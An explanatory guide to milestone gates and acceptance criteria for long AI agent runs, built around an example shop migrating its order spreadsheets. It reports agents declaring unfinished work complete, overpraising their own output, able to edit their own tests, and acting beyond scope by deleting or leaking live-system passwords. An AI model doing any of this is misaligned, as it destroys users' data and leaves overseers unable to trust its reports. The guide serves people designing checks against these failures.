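# Milestone Gates and Acceptance Criteria in Long AI Agent Tasks

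## What a milestone gate is and which failures it is meant to catch

A milestone gate is a check at the end of one part of a long task that determines whether the work continues. Managers and engineers have used such checks on human projects for half a century. Developers now also use them for AI agents, which can run for hours or days while nobody watches the individual steps. The task is divided into parts, and the criteria for each part are written down beforehand. If a part doesn't meet its criteria when checked, the work stops. How well gates protect a task depends on what tends to go wrong in a long run and whether anyone anticipated it.

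### Agents, harnesses and context windows

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop until it judges a task finished or something stops it. The tools let it read files, run programs or click through a web page. The *harness* is the software around the model, which supplies its instructions and tools, carries out its commands and limits what it may do. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, repeats other developers' equation, "coding agent = AI model(s) + harness", and argues that most of the leverage comes from the harness. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, read the source code of four open-source harnesses and concluded that the same model becomes a completely different agent in each. A *run* is everything the agent does on one task, from the request to the final delivery.

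A model's *context window* is the most text it can read at once. The request, the agent's earlier steps and the output of every tool have to fit inside it. Windows have grown to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* (2026) that a day-long run overflows even these and that performance declines well before the window is full.

Harnesses commonly handle a limited context window in two ways. In *compaction*, the harness replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a *context reset*, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a handoff file from its predecessor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a March 2026 post on harness design that compaction preserves continuity, while a reset lets the next agent start without the old history but works only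 if the handoff file contains enough for that agent to continue.

Neither method checks anything. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared 176 matched settings across four models and found that most of the benefit of context management came from preventing overflow. Context management made runs longer without much changing how the agents behaved, so an agent on the wrong track can stay on it for longer.

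### A shop moves its order records

The example throughout is a shop that has kept its orders in spreadsheets, one file per year. The owner asks an agent to move the records into a database, build a page for searching them, produce a monthly tax report and switch the shop over to the new system. No order may go missing, and the old files must stay untouched. Written down, these requirements are the *specification*, or spec, which defines what the agent must achieve and which limits it must respect.

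Without gates, the job could go wrong like this. The agent sees that a recent spreadsheet puts the month first in its dates and writes an import program that assumes this format, but the 2019 file puts the day first. The program records an order from 4 July, written 04/07, as 7 April. It skips an order from 25 July, written 25/07, because there is no month 25, and adds a line to a log that nobody reads. It does the same with every date after the twelfth of a month, so about three in five of that year's orders are missing from the import.

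The agent then builds the search page, tries a dozen customers from recent years and finds them all. The tax report adds up whatever is in the database, and the totals look plausible. The context window is nearly full by now, and the compaction summary includes "import complete" but omits the sentence about the old files. An hour later, while trying to fix a formatting bug, the agent tidies a column in one of the spreadsheets and saves it. In the last session, the agent finds a database, a search page and a report, so it switches the shop over and reports success. The problem surfaces months later, when the tax office asks about 2019.

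With gates, the four parts of the job become *milestones*, each ending in a checkable result. Each milestone has *acceptance criteria*, which are conditions set before the work starts that it must meet to count as done. For the import, one criterion might be that the database holds exactly as many orders as the spreadsheets have rows. The *gate* is the check of those criteria. The *executor* is the agent that does the work, and the *checker* is the program, person or other agent that judges it. Under the *stop rule*, the run must halt when a gate fails.

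The row count would have caught the missing 2019 orders before the agent built anything on them, but not the orders that landed in the wrong month. Someone would have had to think of checking each month's total against another source, such as the figures the shop filed at the time.

### What goes wrong in long runs

The shop's imaginary run contains most of the failures that developers describe in real ones. The first is attempting everything at once. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes Claude Opus 4.5 working through many context windows with little more than a request to build a clone of claude.ai. The agent tended to try to build the whole application in one go, and it often ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session inherited half-written code without notes, so it had to guess what had happened and spent much of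 its time getting the basic application to work again. Compaction did not fix this, because the summaries did not always pass clear instructions to the next session.

Agents can run out of time as well as room. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 tasks, most with a 90-minute limit. It scored each run from 0 to 1, as a weighted average over subtasks, and counted a score of at least 0.95 as solved. The best model solved 28.3% of the tasks. Of 660 unsolved runs that the researchers sorted by cause, 518 were still going when time ran out, with average scores of only 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents could carry out many correct actions in sequence but could not turn them into a finished product in time. Gates help with this only indirectly. Small milestones leave less work half-done when time runs out, but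 every check also uses some of that time, and the researchers list repeated verification loops among the things worth cutting.

Stopping too early is the opposite fault, and it has several causes. In the claude.ai experiment, a later session would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, which developers nicknamed "context anxiety". Some agents misjudge how much work is left. Of the runs that Li and colleagues examined, 124 ended because the agent quit with the task unsolved. In 14 of these, it had a score of at least 0.75, so most of the work was done. Seven different models stopped short on the same task, each with about 20 minutes left.

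A gate might not have helped in those 14 cases. The checks that the agents could see covered file formats and a few simple examples, while most of the score came from hidden tests with harder inputs. An agent could fix every visible fault and still fall short, and a gate that used only the visible checks would have let the same work through.

Asking the agent whether its work is good enough does not help much either. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post, agents tend to praise their own output confidently, even when a human can see that it is mediocre. The tendency is worst in matters of taste, such as how a web page looks, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with a checkable answer. This is the main reason to give the executor and the checker separate roles.

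The earlier an unnoticed error occurs, the more damage it does. In the shop, the misread dates spoil the tax report even though the code that produces the report is correct. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100 and never discovers its mistakes. The chance that everything is still right after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 239 steps, the average number of rounds per run in the benchmark above, it is about 9%. Real agents find and repair many of their own mistakes, so the true decline is slower, but Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which errors accumulated over long runs even in models that did well on short ones. A gate can shorten the stretch over which a mistake spreads before somebody looks, though it doesn't change the error rate of a single step.

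The mistake may also be in the specification, in which case a gate that checks the work against it will pass work that repeats the mistake. When Anthropic had one agent write a detailed product description for another to build from, it had the first agent avoid technical details because it worried that an early wrong decision would cause errors in all the later work.

In *drift*, the slowest of these failures, the work gradually departs from the specification without anyone approving a change. Osmani traces it to repeated summarizing, which makes the original goal a little less precise each time, and calls it the most common reason agents do something their users never asked for. The tidied spreadsheet is a small example, in which each step seemed reasonable to an agent that no longer had the owner's sentence in front of it.

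Some of these failures will disappear. Context anxiety had largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the resets Anthropic had added to deal with it became unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* draws the general lesson that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Misjudged completion seems likely to last longer, since the 14 near-misses include models from the summer of 2026.

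### Fagan, Cooper and Scrum

Software teams had the same problems long before agents. When Michael Fagan moved from hardware to software development at IBM in 1971, he was surprised that his colleagues did not agree on what "finished" meant. Requirements could count as finished when the managers had signed them, when they described something testable, or when the designers accepted them and began work. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that people often signed because the deadline had arrived, and rarely understood clearly what they were signing.

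*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, published by Fagan in 1976, divided programming into operations and gave each its own exit criteria, which the work had to meet before the operation counted as complete. Without them, he wrote, a checkpoint is "too negotiable to be useful for process control". A small team inspected the design, and later the code, under a moderator who preferably came from an unrelated project. In the inspection meeting, the team only looked for errors. Repairs came afterwards, and if they touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

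Fagan justified the expense by arguing that correcting an error early cost 10 to 100 times less than correcting it in the last half of the process, though he warned that the IBM figures might not hold everywhere. In a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of six months' use. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found the other 18%. In one systems programming case, inspections found about two thirds of the errors. Even trained inspectors with checklists missed some errors, so some *escaped failures*, meaning real faults in work that has passed its gate, are a normal part of the method.

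The term "gate" became common through the management scholar Robert Cooper and Cooper (1990), *Stage-gate systems*. He wrote about developing new products, and he added the power to end a project. *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System*, also by Cooper, describes a gate before each stage that is both a quality check and a "Go/Kill" decision about further investment. In the method as taught by the company Stage-Gate, a group of business leaders makes that decision by measuring the project against criteria set in advance. They ask whether the team has done its work properly and whether the product is still worth the money. Gates for agents mostly check only the work, though an owner who learns at the import gate that half the old records are unreadable may well want to ask whether the project is still worth paying for.

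The "definition of done" comes from Scrum, a method for small software teams that deliver in cycles of a month or less. It is a single written standard for every piece of work the team produces. Work that falls even slightly short of it does not count as part of the product and goes back on the list of work to do. Acceptance criteria, as used here, are narrower because each set applies to one milestone, so the import and the search page need different ones.

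All three methods assume that workers remember earlier work. Fagan's colleagues disagreed about what "finished" meant, but each kept the same definition from day to day. Anthropic compares a long agent run to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. An agreement reached in conversation would be lost between shifts, so the criteria have to be in a file outside the context window, which the agent has to read in every new session. Osmani adds that the file also prevents the agent from quietly redefining "done" halfway through.

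The checker differs too. Fagan could bring in a moderator from another project, whereas a second agent is often the same model under different instructions. Anthropic found that such a checker still tended to be generous towards a model's work until its developers tuned it to be sceptical. However, an agent's run can include far more gates than a human project could, at least where a program can do the judging. One of Fagan's inspections in systems programming took four people a total of 90 to 100 working hours, while a program can compare two row counts in seconds.

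### Gates, progress reports and final tests

Two other practices look much like gates and often go by the same name.

| | When it comes | What happens if the news is bad | In the shop's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | At any time | Nothing, unless a reader acts on it | A note says that the import skipped some rows |
| Gate | At the end of each milestone | The run halts, or the work goes back for repair | The row counts differ, so work on the search page does not begin |
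| Final test | After all the work | Somebody rejects or repairs the finished whole | The owner tries the new system before the switch |

The harness in Anthropic's November 2025 post had its agents keep a progress file, a log of what each session had done. The log helps with lost memory, because the next session can read it and continue the work, but it can't stop the run. If the executor writes "import complete" in it, the next session will most likely treat the import as done, even if it isn't.

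A final test can reject work, but only after the agent has stopped. The grader in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* is a final test. It scores many separate subtasks, as a series of gates would, but it runs only once, at the end. The same checker can be a gate or a final test depending on where the developer puts it. Anthropic at first had an evaluating agent judge every stage of a build, and a stage failed if it fell below any of the evaluator's thresholds. After releasing the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluator to a single pass at the end, which made it a final test.

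Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* describes a recent borderline case, a command called /goal that lets the user state a condition for success. Each time Claude tries to stop, a second model checks the condition. If it isn't met, Claude goes back to work, unless a set number of turns has passed. This directly addresses early finishing. But the check runs only when Claude tries to stop, so in the shop example it would first examine the orders after the search page and the tax report had already been built on them.

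## Dividing a long task into milestones

The shop's four milestones follow the owner's request: an import, a search page, a tax report and the switch. The work could be divided differently, and the choice affects what each gate can check and how much work an error can spoil before anyone looks.

### Phases, features, slices and subgoals

Dividing a task by *phase* separates kinds of work. In the spec-driven tools Spec Kit and Kiro, the agent first writes a specification, then plans, then builds. Anthropic describes a similar sequence for its coding agent, Claude Code, which explores, plans and implements. OpenAI's guide to modernizing old programs with its agent Codex also divides the work by phase. It uses four files to set out which code will change, what the new system should look like and how to check that its behaviour hasn't got worse.

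Mistakes in a specification or plan are easy to fix, but at the early gates a checker has only those documents to review. If the shop's plan wrongly states that every spreadsheet puts the month first, a checker who compares the plan with the specification won't catch the error, because the specification doesn't mention date formats. The build also remains one very large milestone unless someone divides it further.

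When a task is divided by *feature*, each milestone is something the finished product can do, such as finding a customer's orders by name. A checker can test each feature as a user would. This suits the search page better than the import, which users never see even though every feature depends on it.

A *thin slice* is a narrow version of the whole job that works from end to end. The agent could import one year's orders, make them searchable and produce their tax reports before it touches any other year. In a software migration example from *The ExecPlan Pattern* (Vaughan, 2026), one milestone sends a single kind of request to the new service and keeps the old path as a fallback. A slice shows early whether the parts work together, but only for the cases it contains. If the agent starts with 2019, the misread dates show up when somebody compares the reports with the figures filed that year.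 If it starts with a recent file, in which the month does come first, everything passes.

The agent can also work without a fixed list and choose its next subtask only after checking the last one, as in *LongHorizon-Harness*, a system for agents that operate desktop applications and the terminal. Wang, Gooding and colleagues tested this kind of planning at Google DeepMind in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). On WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck midway in nearly half of its runs, which they attributed to poor planning during the run and goals that were too distant. Choosing subgoals along the way raised the success rate of Gemini models by about 10 percentage points.

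Those web tasks are much shorter than the shop's job, and the models date from 2025. Acceptance criteria also can't be written in advance for subtasks that haven't been chosen yet, and an agent that sets its own next goal can set an easy one. One compromise is to fix the criteria for the finished job at the start and let the agent choose its subtasks as it works.

### Anthropic's list of 200 features

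The harness that Anthropic described in November 2025 is a detailed example of division by feature. Its developers built it after the failed attempts to clone claude.ai. An *initializer agent* runs once, and a *coding agent* runs in every later session. Both have the same tools and system prompt, and only their first request differs.

The initializer expands the user's request into a list of more than 200 features. Each entry has a description, steps for testing it and a field called "passes", which starts as false. For example, one entry requires the "New Chat" button to create a fresh conversation. To test it, the agent opens the main page, clicks the button and checks that a new conversation exists, that the chat area shows its welcome state and that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The initializer also begins the progress file, saves a first version of the code in Git (which keeps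 every saved version) and writes a script that starts the application.

Each later session then follows a routine:

1. The agent confirms which directory it is in and reads the progress file and the recent Git history.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that doesn't pass yet.
3. It starts the application, opens a chat, sends a message and waits for a reply. If this fails, it repairs the fault before adding anything.
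4. It builds the one feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
5. If the feature works, it changes "passes" to true. Its instructions forbid any other change to the list.
6. It saves the code in Git with a description and adds a summary to the progress file.

The developers added most of these rules in response to failures they had seen. When Claude starts a session and finds a half-built application, it also finds a long list of features that don't pass, so it has less reason to declare the job done. The browser test was added because, without it, Claude often tested only parts of the code or sent requests directly to the server, and didn't notice that the feature failed for a user. After experimenting with file formats, Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, because Claude was less likely to rewrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

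The executor decides whether its own work passes, which is the weak point. The rule against editing the tests is a prompt instruction, which an agent can break. The browser tool also didn't show Claude some things, including the browser's own alert boxes, and features that relied on those boxes tended to have more bugs. Anthropic built the harness for web applications and only expected that some of the lessons would apply to work such as scientific research or financial modelling.

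Newer models may need less of this. Anthropic removed the feature-by-feature stages from its March 2026 harness once Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a build coherent without them. But Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends much of the routine for tasks that span several context windows. It advises using a special prompt for the first window, writing tests in a structured file before work starts, forbidding the agent to remove or edit those tests, and running a basic test of the whole application before adding features in each session.

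### Why a fixed number of turns makes a poor milestone

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) define each stage of a task by an acceptance condition. They argue against dividing the task by a fixed number of turns because a single command can change hundreds of files, while the search for one difficult bug can take many turns and change nothing. A gate after every 50 turns of the agent's loop would be simpler, but in the shop example the fiftieth turn might come halfway through the import, when the row count is bound to be wrong. A checker could then judge only whether the work looked reasonable so far.

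The length of a run reveals little about progress, as results in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show. The paper reports tests of seven models on MettleBench, its new benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, and counts each model output or tool use as an event. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the tasks with an average of 50.5 events per run, while Kimi K2.5 solved 28.0% with 312.4. Qwen3.7-Max solved the most, 73.2%, with 126.3. A gate after every 50 events would have come about once in GPT-5.4's average run and six times in Kimi's, on the same tasks.

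Length limits are still useful as warnings. Vaughan recommends that each milestone fit within a predictable number of tokens, and treats a phase that keeps exceeding its budget as a sign that the milestones are too large. *ExecPlans and PLANS.md*, also by Vaughan (2026), advises developers to keep milestones small and independently verifiable. An exhausted budget is a good reason to inspect the work, but it doesn't show whether the agent was working on a hard problem or repeating the same mistake.

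### The chance of passing every stage

Once stages have acceptance conditions, it is possible to estimate how likely an agent is to pass them all. Peng and colleagues write qᵢ for the chance that it passes stage i, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. The chance of passing all n stages is the product of these:

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If the agent has a 0.9 chance of completing each of the shop's four milestones, its chance of completing all four is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so the whole job fails about one time in three. Dividing the work more finely does not in itself lower the overall chance of success. If the agent has a 0.9 chance of completing the import, two equally difficult halves must each have a chance of about 0.95, and their product is still 0.9.

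The formula is exact if the qᵢ come from full runs along a fixed path. Peng and colleagues instead use it to predict how often the agent will complete the whole task. They propose starting the agent at each stage from a prepared checkpoint with the earlier stages complete, measuring how often it passes that stage, and multiplying the pass rates. This assumes that every stage is required, that the checkpoints could all occur in the same run, and that the agent cannot recover from a failure. A fresh start may also spare the agent the long history and untidy files it would have in a real run.

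The researchers then compare the prediction with the success rate of complete runs. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the actual rate. If the shop's agent completed the job only 33% of the time instead of the predicted 66%, the residual would be about 0.69. A residual of zero would mean that the prediction was right. A positive residual shows that complete runs succeed less often than the results for the separate stages suggest, but further experiments are needed to find out why.

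Gates are meant to give the agent a chance to fix its failures. Suppose that each gate in the shop catches every failure and the agent gets one more attempt, again with a 0.9 chance of passing. The chance of passing each milestone rises to 0.99, and the chance of passing all four rises to about 0.96. The gain will usually be smaller because real gates miss some failures and an agent may well repeat its first mistake.

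Two tasks with the same number of stages can also differ in how many stages a failure affects. Peng and colleagues therefore count both the required stages and the *dependency depth*, which is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage depends on the one before it. A hundred independent renamings have a depth of one. The shop's job has four stages but a depth of three, because the search page and the tax report both need the import but not each other. If the import fails its gate, the other three stages have to wait. A fault in the search page must delay the switch but need not delay the tax report.

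### Making a skipped stage visible

An agent can violate such a dependency without causing any error message. Zhuang and colleagues had to rule this out when they built MettleBench, because they wanted long tasks that an agent could not reduce to a single requirement. They set four conditions:

- The task has at least four stages in sequence, and each can start only when the previous one has produced its deliverables.
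- Later deliverables quote values that earlier stages produced during the run, in at least two places. These can be counts, identifiers or *digests*, which are short fingerprints computed from a file that change when the file does.
- The task includes either two defects, the second of which appears only after the agent repairs the first, or a log of at least 30 entries that the agent must reconstruct.
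- It has at least five acceptance criteria.

The researchers also tested whether the dependencies were real. For every task, a reference solution did the work in a valid order, and a second run ignored the dependencies. They admitted the task only if the first run met every criterion and the second failed at the criterion whose precondition it had removed. The starting files also had to fail, to ensure that the task wasn't solved before any work began.

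The order of milestones can determine whether an agent completes a task. In one task, the agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover colleagues' lost work, which survives only in old versions that no current branch includes. Removing the passwords requires discarding old versions. If the agent does this before recovering the work, the work is permanently lost and the agent can no longer meet the criterion.

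The shop could adopt the second condition. Its specification might require each tax report to state how many orders the database holds and to give the digest of the order table that the checker recorded at the import gate. An agent that had skipped the import would have no values to quote, and one that had changed the table afterwards would produce a different digest. The quoted values would show that the import took place and that the report used its result. But a faulty import also has a count and a digest, so the shop would still have to compare the database with the spreadsheets to notice the missing 2019 orders.

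### Where the division fails

Milestones can each pass their gates and still not work together. Suppose the import stores amounts in cents, but the agent tests the tax report on invented orders with amounts in euros. Both milestones pass, and the first report on real orders shows amounts a hundred times too high.

Peng and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measure how much worse agents perform when they build on their own work. SWE-Milestone contains 98 milestones from seven software projects. Agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from a clean reference version of the code, but the best score was 38.03% when they worked continuously on one version. On the scikit-learn project, one agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. In ChainSWE, which uses chains of bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all earlier repairs were correct and 36.5% when they inherited their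 own repairs. Of the 663 later failures among agents that inherited their own repairs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when they started from correct code.

These figures don't distinguish between two causes. Some of the inherited work was probably wrong, and a good gate could have stopped it. Other work may have passed its own tests but been hard to build on, in which case a gate for that milestone alone would have let it through. Catching the second kind takes a gate that tests the parts together, for example by producing a tax report from the imported orders. Anthropic's coding agent runs a small test of this kind when it tries a chat at the start of each session.

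Other requirements are missed because they belong to no milestone. In one MettleBench run, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, build a catalogue and leave six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. It repaired the library correctly but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals. The run met nine of its ten criteria. A gate that tested only the library would have passed this work. Zhuang and colleagues classed 110 of the benchmark's 640 criteria as concerning the preservation of evidence, so such requirements were common.

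In the shop, only some of the owner's requirements fit neatly into one milestone:

| Requirement | Where it seems to belong | Where else it needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| No order may go missing | Import | The switch, for orders placed since the import |
| The old files stay untouched | Nowhere | Every gate |
| A page for searching orders | Search page | After the switch, when new orders must appear in it |
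| A monthly tax report | Tax report | The import, because a misread date moves an order to another month |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. The row counts can match on the day of the import, but customers keep buying while the agent builds the search page, and those orders go into the old spreadsheets. If the gate before the switch checks only that the new system works, the shop loses those orders even though every milestone met its criteria.

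Finally, the plan behind the milestones can be wrong. If it calls for a database table that holds only one product per order, the import will force orders with several products into that format, and the resulting errors will carry over to the search page and the tax report. The broad product descriptions that Anthropic used reduce this risk, but somebody then has to turn them into testable criteria.

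Peng and colleagues say the division itself needs review, because its quality limits every result that depends on it. They recommend that subject experts write or check it. They also accept help from a language model, provided each stage's acceptance condition is tested against results known to be correct. For the shop, the expert is the owner, who knows that customers often buy several things at once.

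## Writing acceptance criteria before the work starts

A criterion is useful at a gate only if a checker who doesn't trust the executor can apply it and reach a clear verdict. The shop's owner might describe the first milestone as "the import works." The agent could honestly have agreed, because its import program finished without crashing, even though many of the 2019 orders never reached the database.

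### Rewriting "the import works"

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) draws on the specifications of 114 open-source projects and interviews with 15 practitioners. It describes a verifiable requirement as one that states what counts as success, how to check it, which situations the check must cover and when the checking is complete. For example, one project required its tests to exercise at least 80% of its server code and supplied a command that fails below that figure.

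To meet this standard, the owner first has to replace "the import works" with something a checker can observe. "Every order is in the database" is better, but an agent could look up a dozen orders, find them and stop. The row count from the earlier example is stricter, but it can still be right by accident if the program skips one order and imports another twice. Comparing the order numbers is safer.

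The result also depends on the starting state and on what the checker does. Suppose the agent noticed 30 missing orders and typed them into the database by hand. All the order numbers would match, but the import program would still be broken. The shop needs that program again just before the switch, to bring in the orders placed since the first import. The checker therefore has to start with an empty database and run the program itself.

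Checking that order numbers match won't catch a July order imported with an April date. To catch that, the checker needs an expected value that doesn't come from the import. If the agent runs its import, reads off a total of €9,120 for July 2019 and writes that figure into a test, the test will pass however wrong the dates are. The shop's old tax returns are an independent source, and the specification can name them as the reference. If a return is wrong, a correct import will fail the gate and the owner will have to look into it, but that does much less harm than a wrong import that passes.

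*3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, avoids circular tests by having a separate agent write the acceptance criteria before any game exists. This agent bases the criteria on the rest of the specification. The tests must follow from those requirements and never from a game's code.

The criteria so far describe what should happen to good data. The owner also needs a refusal case, which specifies what the program must do when it can't do the job properly, and a limit on what the agent may touch. The criteria should also specify what evidence the checker must keep, because a note reading "import verified" doesn't prove that the import worked. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web applications, counts a criterion as passed only if an audit upholds the verdict.

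"The import works" has now become five lines:

1. Given an empty database and the original spreadsheets, when the checker runs the import program once, then every order number in the spreadsheets occurs exactly once in the database, and no other order numbers occur there.
2. For every month, the total of the imported orders equals the figure in the shop's tax return, to the cent.
3. If a date is impossible in the format declared for its file, then the import program must stop, name the file and the row, and leave the database as it was.
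4. After the import, every spreadsheet has the same digest that the checker recorded before the run began.
5. The checker saves the lists of missing and extra order numbers, the two sets of monthly totals, and the digests.

The checker can test the third line by adding an order dated 31 February to a copy of one file. In the original run, this rule would have stopped the program at the first impossible date in the 2019 file.

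### Six forms of criteria

The five lines mix several forms, and each form suits some requirements better than others.

| Form | A line for the shop |
|---|---|
| EARS sentence | When a customer places an order after the switch, the new system shall record it in the database. |
| Given/When/Then scenario | Given a customer with orders in 2019 and 2024, when the owner searches for the customer's name, then the page lists the orders from both years. |
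| List of test steps | Open the search page, enter an order number, click the result and compare the amount with the spreadsheet. |
| Executable test | A program produces the report for July 2019 and fails if the total differs from the tax return. |
| Property that must always hold | Every order in the database belongs to exactly one customer. |
| Graded rubric | The search page meets at least eight of its ten criteria, including the one that a search finds all of a customer's orders. |

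In *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (2009), Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at Rolls-Royce, who worked on control systems for aircraft engines, proposed a standard form for requirements. Each requirement consists of optional preconditions, an optional trigger, the system's name, the word "shall" and the system's response. The opening word shows the type of requirement. "When" introduces an event, "while" a state and "where" an optional feature, and a requirement that always applies has no such opening word. "If" and "then" are reserved for unwanted situations, such as a failed sensor. Mavin and colleagues gave these their own form because, in their experience, early requirements often left them out.

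Mavin and colleagues tried EARS on part of an airworthiness regulation, counting eight kinds of fault before and after they rewrote it. Five kinds disappeared. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one document, and the same group devised the rules, adjusted them along the way and did the rewriting. The group also recommended EARS mainly for high-level requirements.

The spec-driven tool Kiro has adopted the format for coding agents. According to Kiro's *Feature Specs* page, developers can translate each such requirement directly into test cases, but this works only if the requirement describes something testable. For example, "When the owner searches for a customer, the system shall respond appropriately" is a well-formed EARS sentence, but it can't be tested because it doesn't define an appropriate response.

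The international standard ISO 29148, as *ReqSeek* (2026) summarizes it, recommends similar sentences with one capability each and uses "shall" for anything mandatory. The verb seems to affect agents as well. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

A *Given/When/Then scenario* always includes the starting state, which an EARS sentence may leave out. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives this example: given a payment that has gone through, when a customer requests a refund of no more than that amount, then the system pays it exactly once, however often the request is repeated. A test can send the request twice and check that the accounts show one refund. The template for the tool Spec Kit, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, calls for scenarios in this form and an independent way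 to test each user story, which is a short description of something a user wants to do.

*Test steps* state the actions as well, like the "New Chat" entry in Anthropic's feature list. An agent with a browser or a person with no programming knowledge can follow them, but each set of steps covers only one path through the product.

*Executable tests* leave the least to the checker's judgment. Those in *3D GameDev Arena* send real inputs to a game running in a browser with no visible window, then read the game's internal state and logs to check its rules. They run on a copy of the delivered game and must not change its functions or rules. They don't check anything visual, so a game could pass and still look terrible. A large number of passing tests may also be hard to interpret. One practitioner complained to Claudino and colleagues that an agent might report 780 passed tests without the developer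 knowing what any of them covered.

*Properties* are conditions that must remain true whatever the agent does. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on estimating whether an agent has succeeded, uses success criteria of this kind. For example, a coding agent must implement every requirement without breaking anything that worked before, and an agent working in a company's systems must keep the links between database records intact. Because properties can be checked at any time, they suit requirements that belong to no single milestone, such as leaving the old files untouched.

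*Rubrics* are for qualities that come in degrees. Anthropic found that "Is this design beautiful?" was hard to answer consistently, so it gave its agents four criteria for web pages: coherence of the design, originality, technical craft and ease of use. It put more weight on coherence and originality because Claude already did well on the other two. It also supplied examples with detailed scores to bring the checker's scores closer to the developer's taste.

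The wording of these criteria influenced the designs before the checker had judged any of them. When the rubric said that the best designs were "museum quality", the pages began to look alike. Criteria that an executor reads also act as part of its instructions.

An average score can hide a fatal fault. *JoyFrontBench* therefore combines a minimum score with mandatory criteria. For a core task, let A be the share of its criteria that the work meets:

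A = criteria met / all criteria

The task is accepted only if A is at least 0.8 and the work meets every mandatory criterion. The whole application is accepted only if it runs and all its core tasks are accepted on the same version. If the shop's search page meets nine of ten criteria, it scores 0.9, but it still fails if the unmet criterion is a mandatory one, such as finding all of a customer's orders. The researchers chose the 0.8 threshold using the public part of their benchmark, and it has no special meaning elsewhere. For the import, for example, a pass mark of 80% would allow one order in five to be lost.

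### Stating what the agent may not touch

Acceptance criteria usually describe what the agent should produce, but they also need to cover side effects, because agents sometimes do more than they were asked. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs and recorded any action outside the request. In one job, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products deleted the passwords.

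A pilot experiment tested whether stating the limits helps. Each of its 76 scenarios had two prompts, identical except that one stated the authorized scope. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 acted out of scope in 0.0% of runs with this statement and 17.1% without it. Omitting the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

The effect may be much smaller in general. Qu and colleagues selected the pilot scenarios by hand and regard the result as an upper bound. In their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the prompt, the files and the temptations, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They saw the pilot result partly as a warning about benchmarks. If the prompt states the limits, the agent can follow the text without having to work out the boundary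 for itself, which is a problem for a benchmark but would suit a shop owner.

A list of forbidden files protects only what somebody thought to put on it. The owner may remember the order spreadsheets but forget the supplier contracts in the next folder. Saying where the agent may write and forbidding everything else is safer. Reading can cause harm too. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized actions in about one in five harmless tasks. In one task much like the shop's, all four combinations of agent and model were asked only to move an old database to a new layout, and all four leaked the passwords for the live system.

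The surrounding software can matter more than the prompt. In the main benchmark of Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that asks before it continues. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* likewise calls a constraint that no tool can enforce "a wish rather than a constraint". Its example, a rule against modifying a program's accounting code, is easy to check automatically. The shop could make the old spreadsheets read-only during the run and still compare their digests at each gate.

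### How much to decide in advance

When a criterion is vague, the agent has to decide what it means. As one practitioner told Claudino and colleagues, the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". If the shop's specification says only that searches must be fast, the agent might test the page on 20 invented orders and conclude that it is fast enough.

The opposite fault is to prescribe how the product must be built. Mavin and colleagues include it in their list of eight faults, along with vagueness. "The database must have an index on the customer's name" is easy to check, but an index is only one way to speed up a search. The gate would fail an agent that found a better solution and pass one that built the index but still had a slow page.

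The criterion "With all the shop's orders in the database, a search by name shows its results within two seconds" avoids both faults because it specifies the amount of data and the result but leaves the method open. Claudino and colleagues studied a specification that did the same for a network tool, requiring it to return results within five seconds for networks of up to 500 devices.

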